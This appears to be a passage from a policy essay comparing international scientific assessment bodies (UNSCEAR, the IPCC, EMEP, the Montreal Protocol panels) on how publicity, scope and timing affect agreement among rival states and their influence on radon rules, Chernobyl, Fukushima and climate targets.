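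The European Union, small island states and many of the poorest countries supported this plan. India, China and Saudi Arabia, among others, resisted it, arguing that a compressed timetable would be hard on scientists from developing countries, who often have less access to journals and fewer colleagues to share the work, and on small ministries that would have to review several long drafts at once. Saudi Arabia also has an obvious interest in keeping new findings out of the stocktake, but the argument about workload may still be right, since the early IPCC lost legitimacy in developing countries for much the same reason. However, some of the governments with the smallest ministries wanted the reports early.

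In Istanbul in January 2024, the IPCC's member governments agreed that the final synthesis should appear by late 2029, but could not agree on dates for the three main reports. They failed again in Sofia that summer, in Hangzhou in February 2025 and in Lima that October. Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of developing countries, cited the standoff in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in June 2026. He thought the politicization of climate change had made the IPCC's approval procedures increasingly difficult.

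The dispute has not stopped work on the reports. In August 2025 the working groups chose 664 authors, who first met near Paris in December. But they started writing without an agreed finish date. The date also matters to other researchers, because it determines how recent a paper can be and still be considered. A special report on cities, planned for early 2027, has its own timetable and was not part of the dispute.

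Publicity played some part in this. Journalists cannot attend the panel's meetings, but the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, a specialist news service, publishes accounts that name the governments on each side. A delegate who gave way in Lima could expect colleagues at home to read about it. But few voters have an opinion on whether a working group should finish in 2028 or 2029. Governments care about the date because of the stocktake. When UNSCEAR postponed its study of the nervous system by two years, no negotiation depended on the result.

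### What an audience changes

The best evidence on how an audience affects experts comes from the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, though it has no foreign rivals in it. Until 1993, its members believed that staff erased the recordings of meetings after writing the minutes. That year they learned that transcripts of old meetings existed, and the Federal Reserve agreed to publish past and future transcripts after a five-year delay. Nothing else about the committee's job changed, so this was almost an experiment.

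In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Ellen Meade and David Stasavage compared the Federal Open Market Committee's discussions before and after members knew that outsiders would read the transcripts. Members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used software to analyse what members talked about in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2018), and they found a benefit as well. Less experienced members covered more topics and used more data after the change, although they also conformed more. Even a fairly specialised audience reading after a delay made members prepare better and take fewer risks.

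For a national delegate, the safe course is usually to repeat the government's position. Suppose that agreeing on a disputed sentence is worth V to a delegation, and that the sentence would cost its government C in later negotiations. Suppose also that people at home would punish the delegation by an amount A if they noticed it giving way, and that the chance of their noticing is p. The delegation gains by agreeing if

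V > C + pA

Closed meetings and a low profile reduce public attention, but they don't change how much a government stands to lose by accepting a finding. If an estimate will determine who pays for cutting emissions, a government may reject it even when nobody is watching. UNSCEAR's estimates usually attract little attention and also carry low stakes for governments, so its record alone cannot show which of the two has mattered more.

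An IPCC meeting in Berlin in April 2014 offers some evidence. Robert Stavins, an American economist, had helped to lead the chapter on international cooperation. A small group of delegates and authors met to settle the part of the summary based on that chapter, and removed about three-quarters of the text. Stavins described the meeting in an open letter to the panel's leaders. He thought the delegates were intelligent and reasonable, but nearly all of them treated any text at odds with their government's position in the climate negotiations as unacceptable. No reporters were in the room, but the delegates worried that another government could quote the summary against them at the next conference. They left the full chapter unchanged, which is much harder to use against an opponent.

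### Two further tests

UNSCEAR has a lower profile than the IPCC, but it also asks a narrower question, gives no policy advice and has less money at stake. A Cold War programme on air pollution helps to separate these possible explanations for why rival states agree on science. The European Monitoring and Evaluation Programme (EMEP) began in 1977 and became part of the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution, which states on both sides of the Iron Curtain signed. EMEP was set up to measure sulphur and other pollutants and work out where they came from. Centres in Oslo and Moscow did the calculations.

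EMEP's calculation is simple in outline. If country j emits an amount eⱼ of sulphur and a fraction aᵢⱼ of it comes down in country i, then the total falling on country i is

dᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼeⱼ + bᵢ

where bᵢ is the sulphur from unknown or distant sources. Measurements of emissions supply the eⱼ, and models of the wind supply the aᵢⱼ. The results form a table that tells each government how much of its pollution came from each of its neighbours. People in the field called such tables "blame matrices". They showed, for example, that most of the sulphur falling on Norway came from abroad.

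Much more money depended on this than on a typical UNSCEAR study, since power stations would need expensive equipment to remove sulphur from their smoke. Acid rain was also front-page news in Scandinavia and West Germany. Yet the programme continued through the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the missile crisis of the early 1980s, so rivals can share a scientific record even when the economic stakes are high.

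However, hardly anyone outside the field had heard of EMEP, so its low profile and its narrow question are both possible explanations. Publicity probably did help in one respect. Leonid Brezhnev had called publicly for European cooperation on the environment in 1975, partly to keep détente going, so his officials had good reason to make EMEP work.

The Soviet Union still limited what it shared. It regarded the exact location of its emissions as sensitive and reported mainly the estimated flow of pollution across its western border. The 1985 agreement to cut sulphur by 30 per cent let each state apply the cut either to its emissions or to the amount crossing its borders, which suited the Soviet Union. Britain, the United States and Poland did not join, so countries did not split over sulphur policy along East-West lines.

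The UN's new panel on nuclear war is a contrasting case. In December 2024 the General Assembly decided to set up a group of 21 scientists to study how a nuclear war would affect health, climate, farming and society. When the First Committee voted on the proposal the month before, 144 states supported it, 30 abstained, and France, Russia and Britain voted against. Britain said that everyone already knew how devastating a nuclear war would be, so a panel was unnecessary.

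Like UNSCEAR, the panel on nuclear war effects was created by the General Assembly, deals with radiation, and has no power over governments. It is also very cheap. In UN General Assembly's *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024), the budget committee put the extra cost for 2025 at $61,400 and asked the UN to absorb it if possible. Ireland and New Zealand paid for the members' first in-person meeting, in September 2025.

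Unlike UNSCEAR's founders, supporters of the Independent Scientific Panel openly wanted an audience. Nakamitsu, who heads the UN's disarmament office, told the panel's members that the public urgently needed to be educated about the dangers of nuclear war (*Remarks at the First Meeting of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2025). A government whose security depends on nuclear weapons may well dislike a scientific report written partly to alarm its voters. Among these cases, the panel provides the best evidence that planned publicity can make states less cooperative.

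It is still hard to separate the effect of the publicity from that of the subject. A confidential study of nuclear war would also have annoyed governments that rely on nuclear weapons, because its findings could be used against their military plans. The vote shows that a promise to stick to science will not reassure a government that expects the findings to hurt it. It is not evidence that rivals cannot agree on the science, since Russia voted with Britain and France at a time when they agreed on little else. The panel's scientists, who serve in a personal capacity, are also not due to report until 2027.

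### Agreement by leaving things out

UNSCEAR's members may agree because the committee leaves out the questions that would divide them. It does not say whether a country should build nuclear power stations or who should compensate people exposed to fallout. If this narrow scope explains the agreement, the agreement may not be worth much, since rival states could agree on almost any subject by excluding what divides them.

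The most contested question in UNSCEAR's field is whether very small doses of radiation cause cancer. In 2012 the committee concluded that nobody could reliably attribute an increase in disease in a population to ordinary, long-term levels of exposure. This does not mean that such exposure is harmless, and scientists with quite different views on low doses could accept it. The disagreement resurfaced in October 2023, when Argentina's representative told the General Assembly that the risks of low doses were conjectural and asked that UNSCEAR's new review of radiation and cancer adhere strictly to the 2012 conclusion. That request is a little alarming, because a government was telling scientists in advance what their study should respect. Argentina was not speaking for any bloc, however, and the disagreement over low doses does not divide Russia and its allies from the West.

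UNSCEAR has also agreed on some facts that members could find unwelcome. In 2016 it concluded that generating electricity from coal had exposed the world's public and workers to more total radiation in 2010 than generating it from nuclear power. This did not suit governments that had campaigned against nuclear power while burning a lot of coal. Its 2024 evaluation of public exposure covers sites in the Marshall Islands, New Mexico, French Polynesia and Kazakhstan where the United States, France and the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons, and UNSCEAR reported that past doses at many of them had been well above natural levels. The evaluation lists only places where estimates had been updated since 2008, and China's site at Lop Nor is not among them. UNSCEAR depends on governments and researchers for its data.

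A limited record can also be useful to states that still disagree. In the same evaluation, UNSCEAR raised its estimate of the average yearly dose from natural sources from 2.4 to 3.0 millisieverts, mainly because it had better radon data from more countries. Any government can compare a disputed exposure with that figure, whatever its view of nuclear power.

Japan and China were both members of UNSCEAR when it reassessed the Fukushima accident in 2021 and found no harm to residents' health that it could directly attribute to radiation. China's representative told the Assembly in October 2023 that her country appreciated this work. Two months earlier, China had banned imports of Japanese seafood because of the discharge of water from the plant. The shared assessment did not settle the dispute over the water, but neither government had to reopen the question of the accident's health effects.

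## How much influence can a little-known body have?

An assessment can win the agreement of rival governments and still change very little. UNSCEAR has considerable influence on the specialists who write radiation rules, and through them on governments that seldom consult it directly. It has much less influence on the public, as the long argument over Chernobyl shows. The IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming got a lot of attention and encouraged many new targets, but nobody has managed to measure its effect on global emissions. The ozone treaty's scientific panels are less famous than the IPCC but have probably done more to change what governments permit.

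### From a cancer estimate to a German law

Radon, which seeps out of rock into buildings, is the most important cause of lung cancer after smoking. In a study that it approved in 2006 and published in 2009, UNSCEAR combined research from Europe, North America and China that had compared radon levels in the homes of people with and without lung cancer. The results were close. For every 100 becquerels per cubic metre of air (a becquerel is one atomic decay per second), the risk rose by 8 per cent in Europe, 10 per cent in North America and 13 per cent in China. UNSCEAR's combined figure was 9 per cent. At a radon concentration C, the risk relative to that of a similar person in a home without radon is therefore

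RR = 1 + 0.09 × C/100

At 300 becquerels, a person's risk over some decades is about 27% higher. The absolute increase is much larger for smokers than for non-smokers because smokers' risk is already high.

The ICRP, which recommends limits on exposure, was waiting for this kind of figure. *Lung Cancer Risk from Radon and Progeny and Statement on Radon* (Tirmarche, Harrison and colleagues, 2010) reviewed the evidence on its behalf and cited UNSCEAR's combined estimate. The review also used newer studies of miners, which led the ICRP to nearly double its estimate of the lifetime risk from a given exposure. In November 2009 the commission had already halved the highest reference level it would accept for homes, from 600 to 300 becquerels. A reference level is the concentration above which authorities should plan to reduce radon, and householders can exceed it without breaking the law.

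The figure of 300 then passed into official rules. The Basic Safety Standards of 2014 set it as the ceiling for homes, and many states base their own regulations on these standards, according to the IAEA's *Radon in buildings*. The Council of the European Union had made the ceiling binding a few months earlier in *Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom* (2013), where Article 74 obliges every member state to set a national reference level no higher than 300. Germany chose exactly 300 in its Radiation Protection Act of 2017, although hardly any German householder has heard of UNSCEAR.

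UNSCEAR's share of the influence on the new rules is very hard to measure, because so many organisations stood between it and the law. When the European Commission (2012) proposed the rules, it pointed to recent epidemiological studies and to the WHO, whose handbook had recommended 100 becquerels where possible and never more than 300. The directive's preamble also cites studies of homes. It mentions UNSCEAR once, in a passage on protecting the environment, as one of four sources of scientific data. The WHO could read the same three sets of studies that UNSCEAR had combined, so Europe might have arrived at 300 without the committee.

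UNSCEAR did not choose the number either. According to *Reference value*, an explanation by Germany's radiation protection office (BfS), the federal and state governments knew that lung cancer increases measurably starting at 100 to 200 becquerels. They also considered that some regions have a lot of radon in the ground, which nobody can remove. A stricter level would have been safer but more expensive, and UNSCEAR leaves that choice to governments.

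### Where specialists and governments went their own way

Specialists do not always follow UNSCEAR, even on radon. For uranium miners and some other workers, regulators have to convert radon exposure into a radiation dose so they can add it to other doses and compare the total with a legal limit. They measure the exposure in working level months, a unit roughly equal to a month's work in air with a standard concentration of radon's decay products. In 2019 UNSCEAR reviewed the evidence and kept its old conversion factor of 5.7 millisieverts per working level month. The ICRP had recently doubled its factor for workers to 10.

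The difference affects how much radon exposure a mine can allow its workers. Under a limit of 20 millisieverts a year, a miner with no other exposure could receive 20/5.7, or about 3.5, working level months by UNSCEAR's factor, but only 2 by the ICRP's. *Managing Exposure Due to Radon at Home and at Work* (2020), from the agencies' joint committee on radiation safety (IACRS), reports that an IAEA technical meeting in October 2019 recommended the ICRP's factor. This was not quite a defeat for UNSCEAR, which uses its factor to estimate the exposure of large populations and does not tell regulators what to use, but the meeting did prefer the factor from the body that writes recommendations.

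An earlier UNSCEAR finding influenced international advice on radiation limits but did not change American rules. In the 1980s, longer follow-up of atomic-bomb survivors and better estimates of their doses showed that radiation caused more cancer than experts had thought. UNSCEAR published new risk estimates in 1988, and the ICRP drew on them in 1990 when it cut its recommended limit for workers from 50 millisieverts a year to an average of 20. Friends of the Earth (1990) complained that the ICRP now accepted a risk four to five times higher without a meaningful cut in the limits. The United States kept its limit of 50 for decades. It had recently completed a long revision of its own rules and saw no point in reopening them, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019). More publicity might have helped, but publishing the estimates two or three years earlier would probably have helped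 more.

The largest claim made for UNSCEAR's influence on governments is that it helped bring about the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests. According to the IAEA, Werner Burkart, one of the agency's deputy heads, said at UNSCEAR's fiftieth anniversary that the committee's early reports had given the test-ban treaties their scientific foundation. Speakers at anniversaries tend to be generous with praise, but the reports of 1958 and 1962 did give both sides figures they could accept. The treaty of 1963 also followed years of public protest and the Cuban missile crisis. UNSCEAR was in the news at the time, so the treaty is poor evidence of what an obscure body can achieve.

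### Whom did people believe about Chernobyl?

UN News' *Atomic radiation body* described UNSCEAR, at its sixtieth anniversary, as once the sole global authority on the effects of atomic radiation but now one of many bodies working on the subject. Someone who wants to know how many people Chernobyl killed can find several answers, and UNSCEAR's is one of the least satisfying.

UNSCEAR published its fullest account of the Chernobyl accident's health effects in 2011. It reported that 134 plant staff and emergency workers had developed acute radiation sickness, and that 28 of them died within months. Among people exposed as children or teenagers, more than 6,000 had developed thyroid cancer by 2005, and 15 of them had died. Radioactive iodine, mostly in milk, had caused a large share of the cases. UNSCEAR also saw signs of additional leukaemia and cataracts among the more heavily exposed clean-up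 workers. It found no other increase in disease that it could clearly attribute to radiation. It declined to estimate how many deaths small doses might eventually cause among the millions of people who received them, because it considered the uncertainty too great.

UNSCEAR refused to estimate how many people Chernobyl would eventually kill, but people wanted a number, so others supplied one. In September 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN bodies (including UNSCEAR) and the governments of the three worst-affected countries, announced that up to 4,000 people could eventually die. Greenpeace published an estimate of 93,000 the following spring. HBO's 2019 drama about the accident gave a range of 4,000 to 93,000 deaths in its closing captions. Neither figure was UNSCEAR's, and viewers could hardly have guessed that a UN committee had spent years on the question and refused to give a number.

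The historian Kate Brown makes the best-known case against the international experts in *Chernobyl's hidden legacy* (2017). In archives in Kyiv and Minsk she found hundreds of reports from the late 1980s in which local doctors described widespread illness, including a doubling of anaemia cases between 1985 and 1988. Soviet health officials blamed fear of radiation and the extra medical checks. Brown replies that censorship had kept doctors from comparing findings or seeing maps of the contamination. She adds that clinics in the affected areas had lost so many staff that they were more likely to miss illness than to over-report it.

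Brown's account of thyroid cancer is harder to answer, because the Soviet doctors turned out to be right. In 1990 Fred Mettler, an American delegate to UNSCEAR, led the medical team of the International Chernobyl Project, which the IAEA had organised at the Soviet Union's request. Soviet doctors gave him slides from 20 children with thyroid cancer, which is very rare at that age, and specialists he consulted in the United States confirmed the diagnosis. The project's 1991 report mentioned the slides but said there was no clear evidence of an increase. In 1992 Keith Baverstock of the WHO and colleagues in Belarus reported the epidemic in *Nature*, where senior radiation scientists disputed it. According to Brown, the WHO and the IAEA did not accept the link to Chernobyl until 1996.

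The 1991 report was the work of the IAEA project, not UNSCEAR. Giovanni Silini, UNSCEAR's secretary in 1986, had argued within months of the accident for a long-term study like the one of Japan's atomic-bomb survivors, but it never took place. But UNSCEAR shared people with the IAEA project, and in 1993 Silini's successor, Burton Bennett, recommended that UN agencies suspend their Chernobyl relief programmes because he thought them unnecessary. Jim Smith, an environmental scientist who has long worked around Chernobyl, has in turn criticised Brown, writing in a harsh review of her later book that she had ignored a great deal of published research.

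Most readers see the UN's radiation experts as a single group. Robert Alvarez, a former adviser at the US Department of Energy, knows the field well. In *Why Government Secrecy Is More Damaging to Public Health Than Nuclear Fallout* (2019), he praised Brown's book and criticised UNSCEAR for a 1992 study that, from his description, appears to be the IAEA project of 1991. If he can confuse the two bodies, ordinary newspaper readers are unlikely to judge UNSCEAR on its own record.

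Surveys rarely ask about UNSCEAR by name, so the evidence on whom the public believed is indirect. For *Subjective health legacy of the Chornobyl accident* (2009), Evelyn Bromet and colleagues interviewed and examined some 850 nineteen-year-olds in Kyiv. Those whose families had fled the area around the plant rated their health worst, although most of the medical examinations and blood tests were normal. People's view of their health therefore did not match the official findings, but the study does not show that they had heard those findings and rejected them.

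Public policy did not follow UNSCEAR closely either. In *Chernobyl's Legacy* (2005), the Chernobyl Forum counted about seven million people in Ukraine, Belarus and Russia who received or could claim special benefits because of the accident. In Ukraine, the number of people officially disabled by it, together with their children, rose from 200 in 1991 to 91,219 in 2001. This was partly because the benefits were valuable when the economy was collapsing, and no politician wanted to take them away. UNSCEAR's conclusions could shape an IAEA standard because only a few dozen experts had to accept them, but changing Ukraine's pension rules would have required acceptance from millions of voters who had good reason to distrust official statements about radiation.

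### The report on 1.5°C

The IPCC wrote its special report to answer a question that governments had asked and could not answer themselves. At the Paris conference in 2015, small island states and their allies wanted a goal of 1.5°C, while many other countries preferred 2°C. In the Paris Agreement, governments promised to keep warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Few researchers had studied what the lower figure would require, so the conference asked the IPCC for a report.

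The panel's 91 authors drew on more than 6,000 studies. They found that the world would probably lose 70 to 90 per cent of its warm-water coral reefs at 1.5°C of warming and nearly all of them at 2°C. Keeping warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 per cent between 2010 and 2030 and reaching net zero around 2050, when people would remove as much carbon dioxide from the atmosphere as they add.

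When the IPCC published the report on 8 October 2018, newspapers across the world put it on their front pages, many with the message that there were 12 years left to prevent disaster. The report made no claim that simple, but 2030 was 12 years away, and climate protesters and politicians repeated the message for years. But Media Matters, an American group that monitors the press, found that the home pages of 28 of the 50 largest American newspapers did not mention the report that day.

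Some of the governments that had asked for the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming disliked its findings. At the climate conference in Katowice in December 2018, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report and wanted only to "note" it. The conference eventually welcomed the report's "timely completion", which avoided endorsing its contents.

The report's influence on targets outside that conference is easy to trace. A week after it was published, British ministers asked their official climate advisers whether the country should strengthen its 2050 target in light of it. The advisers recommended net zero in May 2019, and Parliament made it law that June. In 2021, the Glasgow conference copied the report's figures of a 45 per cent cut by 2030 and net zero around mid-century into its agreed text. By one count, places with net-zero targets accounted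 for 16 per cent of the world economy in mid-2019 and about 90 per cent by the end of 2021.

The report was only partly responsible for this. The Paris Agreement already called for a balance between emissions and removals in the second half of the century. Greta Thunberg had begun her school strike in August 2018, before the report came out, and the price of solar power was falling quickly. The report added a date and a percentage, which made a vague promise easy to write into a law or a company's plans.

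The report has affected governments' pledges much more visibly than it has affected emissions. The world emitted about 37 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2018 and about 38 billion in 2025, when the report's path required emissions to be well on the way to half. Emissions might have risen faster without the report, but nobody can check. Britain's emissions fell after it adopted net zero, but they had already been falling for decades, largely because its power stations burned less coal. The strongest evidence for a benefit comes from the pledges, which are easier to make than cuts in emissions. UNEP's estimate of the warming to expect if governments kept their pledges fell from roughly 3.2°C in 2018 to between 2.3 and 2.5°C in 2025.

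### When do assessments matter?

The research behind the scheme of credibility, salience and legitimacy is the largest study of this question, and it does not treat press coverage as influence. In the late 1990s a group of researchers centred on Harvard began comparing assessments of climate change, acid rain, biodiversity, toxic chemicals and other subjects. Ronald Mitchell, William Clark, David Cash and Nancy Dickson edited the results as *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006). The researchers looked for changes in what they call an issue domain, which includes who takes part in a debate, what those people believe and want, how they frame the problem, and what they do. An assessment can change who takes part long before it changes what they do.

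Their first conclusion is that most of the assessments had little direct effect on policy, and that those that did have an effect often worked slowly and indirectly. For example, scientists in the 1970s reached conclusions about carbon dioxide quite similar to those of the 1985 Villach conference. Governments paid more attention to Villach, partly because several of its participants worked hard to bring the findings to officials.

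The editors also concluded that an assessment works more like a long conversation than a document. Potential users need a chance to say what they want to know, question the answers, and learn how to use them. In one case study, Anthony Patt examined seasonal rainfall forecasts in Zimbabwe. Farmers had reason to doubt forecasts that came from far away and were expressed as probabilities, and meeting the forecasters made them more willing to use the information. In another, Susanne Moser compared how Maine and Hawaii used research on sea-level rise. Global estimates meant little to coastal officials until someone worked out what they implied for a particular shore.

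On this account, a body's influence depends far more on what users think of its work than on how many people have heard of it. UNSCEAR fits well because it has decades of contact with the ICRP and the IAEA, which ask questions it can answer and know how to use the results. It never had that kind of relationship with the villagers around Chernobyl. The 1.5°C report fits less neatly. It was requested, met its deadline and concerned a goal that nearly every government had accepted, but its users still did not do what it implied. Influence also depends on whether users are able and willing to act on a finding.

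### The ozone treaty's panels

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. The best known are the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The treaty originally required industrial countries only to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the late 1990s. The negotiators knew that the science was incomplete, so Article 6 requires governments to review the controls in the light of new information, beginning in 1990 and at least every four years after that. At least a year before each review, the governments must convene panels of experts, which have a year to report.

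There are now three panels.

| Panel | What it assesses | When it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific Assessment Panel | The ozone layer, the gases that harm it, and links with the climate | Every four years, with updates when governments ask |
| Environmental Effects Assessment Panel | What ultraviolet radiation does to health, wildlife, crops and materials | Every four years, with shorter yearly updates |
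| Technology and Economic Assessment Panel | Substitutes and their cost, requests for exemptions, and how much money poorer countries need | Every year, with a full assessment every four years |

The third panel has no real counterpart at UNSCEAR. Many of its members come from industry and know whether a factory can replace a solvent or a foam, and at what cost. Atmospheric chemists could not have advised on practical matters such as how to clean a circuit board. Governments therefore learn from one panel that a chemical does harm and from another that they can do without it. Industry experts may have an interest in the panel's conclusions, which is one reason it has rules on conflicts of interest.

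Some of the panels' findings feed almost directly into legal obligations. For each group of chemicals, the treaty limits a weighted total:

consumption = Σ ODPᵢ × (productionᵢ + importsᵢ − exportsᵢ)

The weight ODPᵢ, or ozone-depleting potential, is how much ozone a tonne of chemical i destroys compared with a tonne of CFC-11. The solvent CFC-113 has a weight of 0.8 in the treaty, so 10 tonnes of it count as 8. If research shows that a weight is wrong, governments can change it.

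Governments can also tighten the schedule for any chemical already on the treaty's list, which is called an adjustment. They try to reach consensus first. If they fail, they can decide by a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developed and most of the developing countries voting. The change binds every country in the treaty six months after formal notice, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

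The first panels reported in 1989 that the agreed cuts would not be enough. In London in June 1990, governments replaced the 50 per cent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000. After the next assessment, in Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the date for industrial countries forward to 1996. The IPCC published its first report between those two meetings, but the climate treaty that followed in 1992 set no binding limits on emissions.

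The panels still follow this timetable. According to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), hundreds of experts contributed to the latest assessment, under four co-chairs from Britain, Rwanda and the United States. The authors held their final meeting in Geneva in July 2026. The executive summary is already out, and the full report is due at the end of the year. An ozone assessment is thus not much quicker than an UNSCEAR study. But unlike with an UNSCEAR study, governments know years in advance when it will arrive and have a meeting at which to use it.

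Governments can also ask the panels for a faster answer. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues at NOAA, the US weather and oceans agency, reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, two years after the world was supposed to have stopped making it. That November, governments asked the panels to investigate. The following spring, other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell sharply. Publicity played a part, because campaigners and newspaper reporters had found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the chemical. The panels would have had more trouble than reporters in investigating factories directly.

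The latest meeting, in Kigali in November 2026, was less decisive. The panels had presented an update on HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, showing that the atmosphere contains more of it than governments' reports can account for. The governments encouraged one another to share data voluntarily and asked the scientists for more analysis, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations. The governments regularly ask for the panels' advice, but they also give the panels instructions. In Kigali they decided that two of the technology panel's committees will normally report only every two years.

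The treaty's overall record is still remarkable. The Ozone Secretariat puts the phase-out of ozone-depleting substances at 99.5 per cent. According to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026), scientists expect the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the treaty to substitutes that warm the climate, to prevent another 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. But the treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up as raw material for other products, and leaks of these are growing. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that such leaks, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

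### A decision-maker who is waiting

The ozone panels are little known, but the ozone hole was one of the great environmental stories of the 1980s and still makes news. In November 2026, ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) gave its greatest extent that year as 10.5 million square miles. Americans had begun giving up spray cans in the 1970s, long before the panels existed. Publicity therefore mattered, because public concern helped to produce a treaty. Once the treaty existed, the scientists who advised it did not need to be well known.

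After that, having a decision-maker ready to act on the findings probably mattered more than publicity. The IPCC's 1.5°C report was far more famous than any ozone assessment, but no meeting of governments could use it to tighten limits that bound them all. The ozone treaty's governments also had an easier job, so the comparison is imperfect. Fairly few companies made CFCs, and some could profit from selling the substitutes, whereas almost every household and business used fossil fuels. A climate treaty with the same rules might have stalled anyway, or governments might have refused to sign it.

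## What does slow assessment cost?

After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, the Japanese government had hours to decide whom to evacuate and days to decide which food to ban. UNSCEAR published its full report on the accident three years later. Its conclusions have held up fairly well, but many of the people who needed them had to decide before the report came out. The same delay would do more damage to a report on AI, because newer systems would have overtaken the ones it described.

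### Reports and decisions after Fukushima

An earthquake and tsunami cut off the plant's power on 11 March 2011, and three of its six reactors suffered severe core damage. By the next evening the government had ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave. On 17 March it set emergency limits on radioactive material in food. In April it extended the evacuation to districts farther north-west, where the wind had carried much of the fallout. UNSCEAR later estimated that prompt evacuation had cut people's doses about tenfold, according to World Nuclear News' *UN reports on Fukushima radiation*. But more than 50 hospital patients died during the evacuation or soon afterwards.

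The first international estimates came from WHO, and UNSCEAR's followed.

| Date | Publication | Newest evidence | What Japan had already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | WHO's first estimates of doses | September 2011 | Evacuated the area, begun screening children's thyroids, set permanent food limits |
| February 2013 | WHO's estimates of health risks | Mainly the same doses | Sorted the evacuated districts by dose and begun cleaning them up |
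| May 2013 | UNSCEAR's main findings, in a press release | Mostly October 2012 | The same |
| April 2014 | UNSCEAR's full report | Mostly October 2012 | Reopened the first district inside the 20-kilometre zone |
| March 2021 | UNSCEAR's update | End of 2019 | Lifted its orders in most of the evacuated area |

WHO wanted figures quickly and preferred to err on the high side. For example, it assumed that people in the worst-affected districts outside the 20-kilometre zone had stayed for four months, although many had left sooner. In February 2013 it estimated that a girl exposed as an infant in the most contaminated area had a 1.25 per cent chance of developing thyroid cancer during her life, compared with the usual 0.75 per cent. The news report *No health risk from Fukushima radiation, UN says* (2013) gives this as a 70 per cent increase. The difference is about five extra cases per thousand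 such girls.

Three months later UNSCEAR announced that the radiation had caused no immediate health effects, and that later effects among the public and most workers probably could not be attributed to it. More than 80 scientists had worked on the draft and 27 states had scrutinised it, according to UN News' *Japan’s 2011 nuclear disaster ‘unlikely’ to have future health affects*. The two UN bodies seemed to disagree because they had answered different questions. WHO had calculated the added risk to a small group of girls, while UNSCEAR had asked whether extra cancers would show up in the statistics for a whole population, where a few cases are hard to detect among thousands.

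Neither body could have guided the evacuation, and emergency planning is outside UNSCEAR's mandate. But for years afterwards, people were still deciding whether to go home. On 1 April 2014 the government let residents return to a district of Tamura, the first district inside the 20-kilometre zone to reopen. UNSCEAR's full report came out the next day, with a UN Information Service press release, *Increase in Cancer Unlikely following Fukushima Exposure* (2014).

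### What the update changed

After its first report, UNSCEAR arranged to keep up with new papers (UNSCEAR 2015), and its white papers of 2015, 2016 and 2017 generally confirmed that report. In 2018 it decided to update the report fully, according to World Nuclear News' *Latest data confirms 'indiscernible' impact of Fukushima radiation*. UNSCEAR released an advance copy of *Levels and effects of radiation exposure due to the accident* on 9 March 2021. Makoto Akashi, who had represented Japan on the committee, told Synodos, a Japanese online magazine, that the committee's evidence consisted of peer-reviewed papers and data such as local governments' measurements.

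The update kept the main conclusion but lowered many of the dose estimates. Researchers had learned more about what people in Japan ate and where they spent their time, which showed that the first report had overestimated some doses, especially those from food. UN Information Service (2021) describes the new estimates as lower than or comparable with the old ones. Among evacuated infants, the highest estimated district average for the thyroid dose fell from about 80 milligrays to about 30.

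This good news came late for some of the people it concerned. A family deciding in 2017 whether to take small children back had only UNSCEAR's earlier estimates, which were too high. Some families may have stayed away because of those estimates, though others did so because they had found jobs and schools elsewhere or no longer trusted the government.

The update was also able to say more about thyroid cancer. Fukushima Prefecture had offered ultrasound scans to everyone aged 18 or younger at the time of the accident, and by the end of 2019 doctors had found more than 200 confirmed or suspected cancers, far more than expected from cancer registries. In 2015 a team led by the epidemiologist Toshihide Tsuda argued that radiation was a likely cause. UNSCEAR concluded that the scans were finding small tumours that doctors would otherwise have missed.

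### How people in Japan received the findings

The Japanese government was content with the update. The Ministry of the Environment's public handbook on radiation says that the update reached many conclusions with less uncertainty than earlier WHO and UNSCEAR assessments. It also explains that policy issues are outside the update's purpose.

Campaigners and some patients were much less happy. Kataoka's *UNSCEAR 2020 Annual Report*, written for the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, called the study a "unilateral assessment". Because of the pandemic, UNSCEAR could not present its findings in Japan until July 2022, 16 months after publishing them. UNSCEAR (2022) announced four days of meetings with the public, journalists, scientists, students and officials. On the second day, a support group for thyroid cancer patients gave the visitors a letter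 in which it asked UNSCEAR to face the realities of the children's illness. University of Chicago's *Featured Topics* (2022) reproduces the letter.

Jiji Press (2022) reported that Gillian Hirth, who had chaired UNSCEAR when the update came out, told reporters in Tokyo that the conclusion was unlikely to change much. Two days later, the committee's visitors held a public meeting that the Japanese broadcaster OurPlanet-TV described as very stormy. Critics pointed to alleged errors in the study, and the visitors replied that the conclusion would stand. The visitors may have been right, since a report can contain mistakes that do not affect its result, but the committee had taken ten years to reach its answer and gave its critics a few hours.

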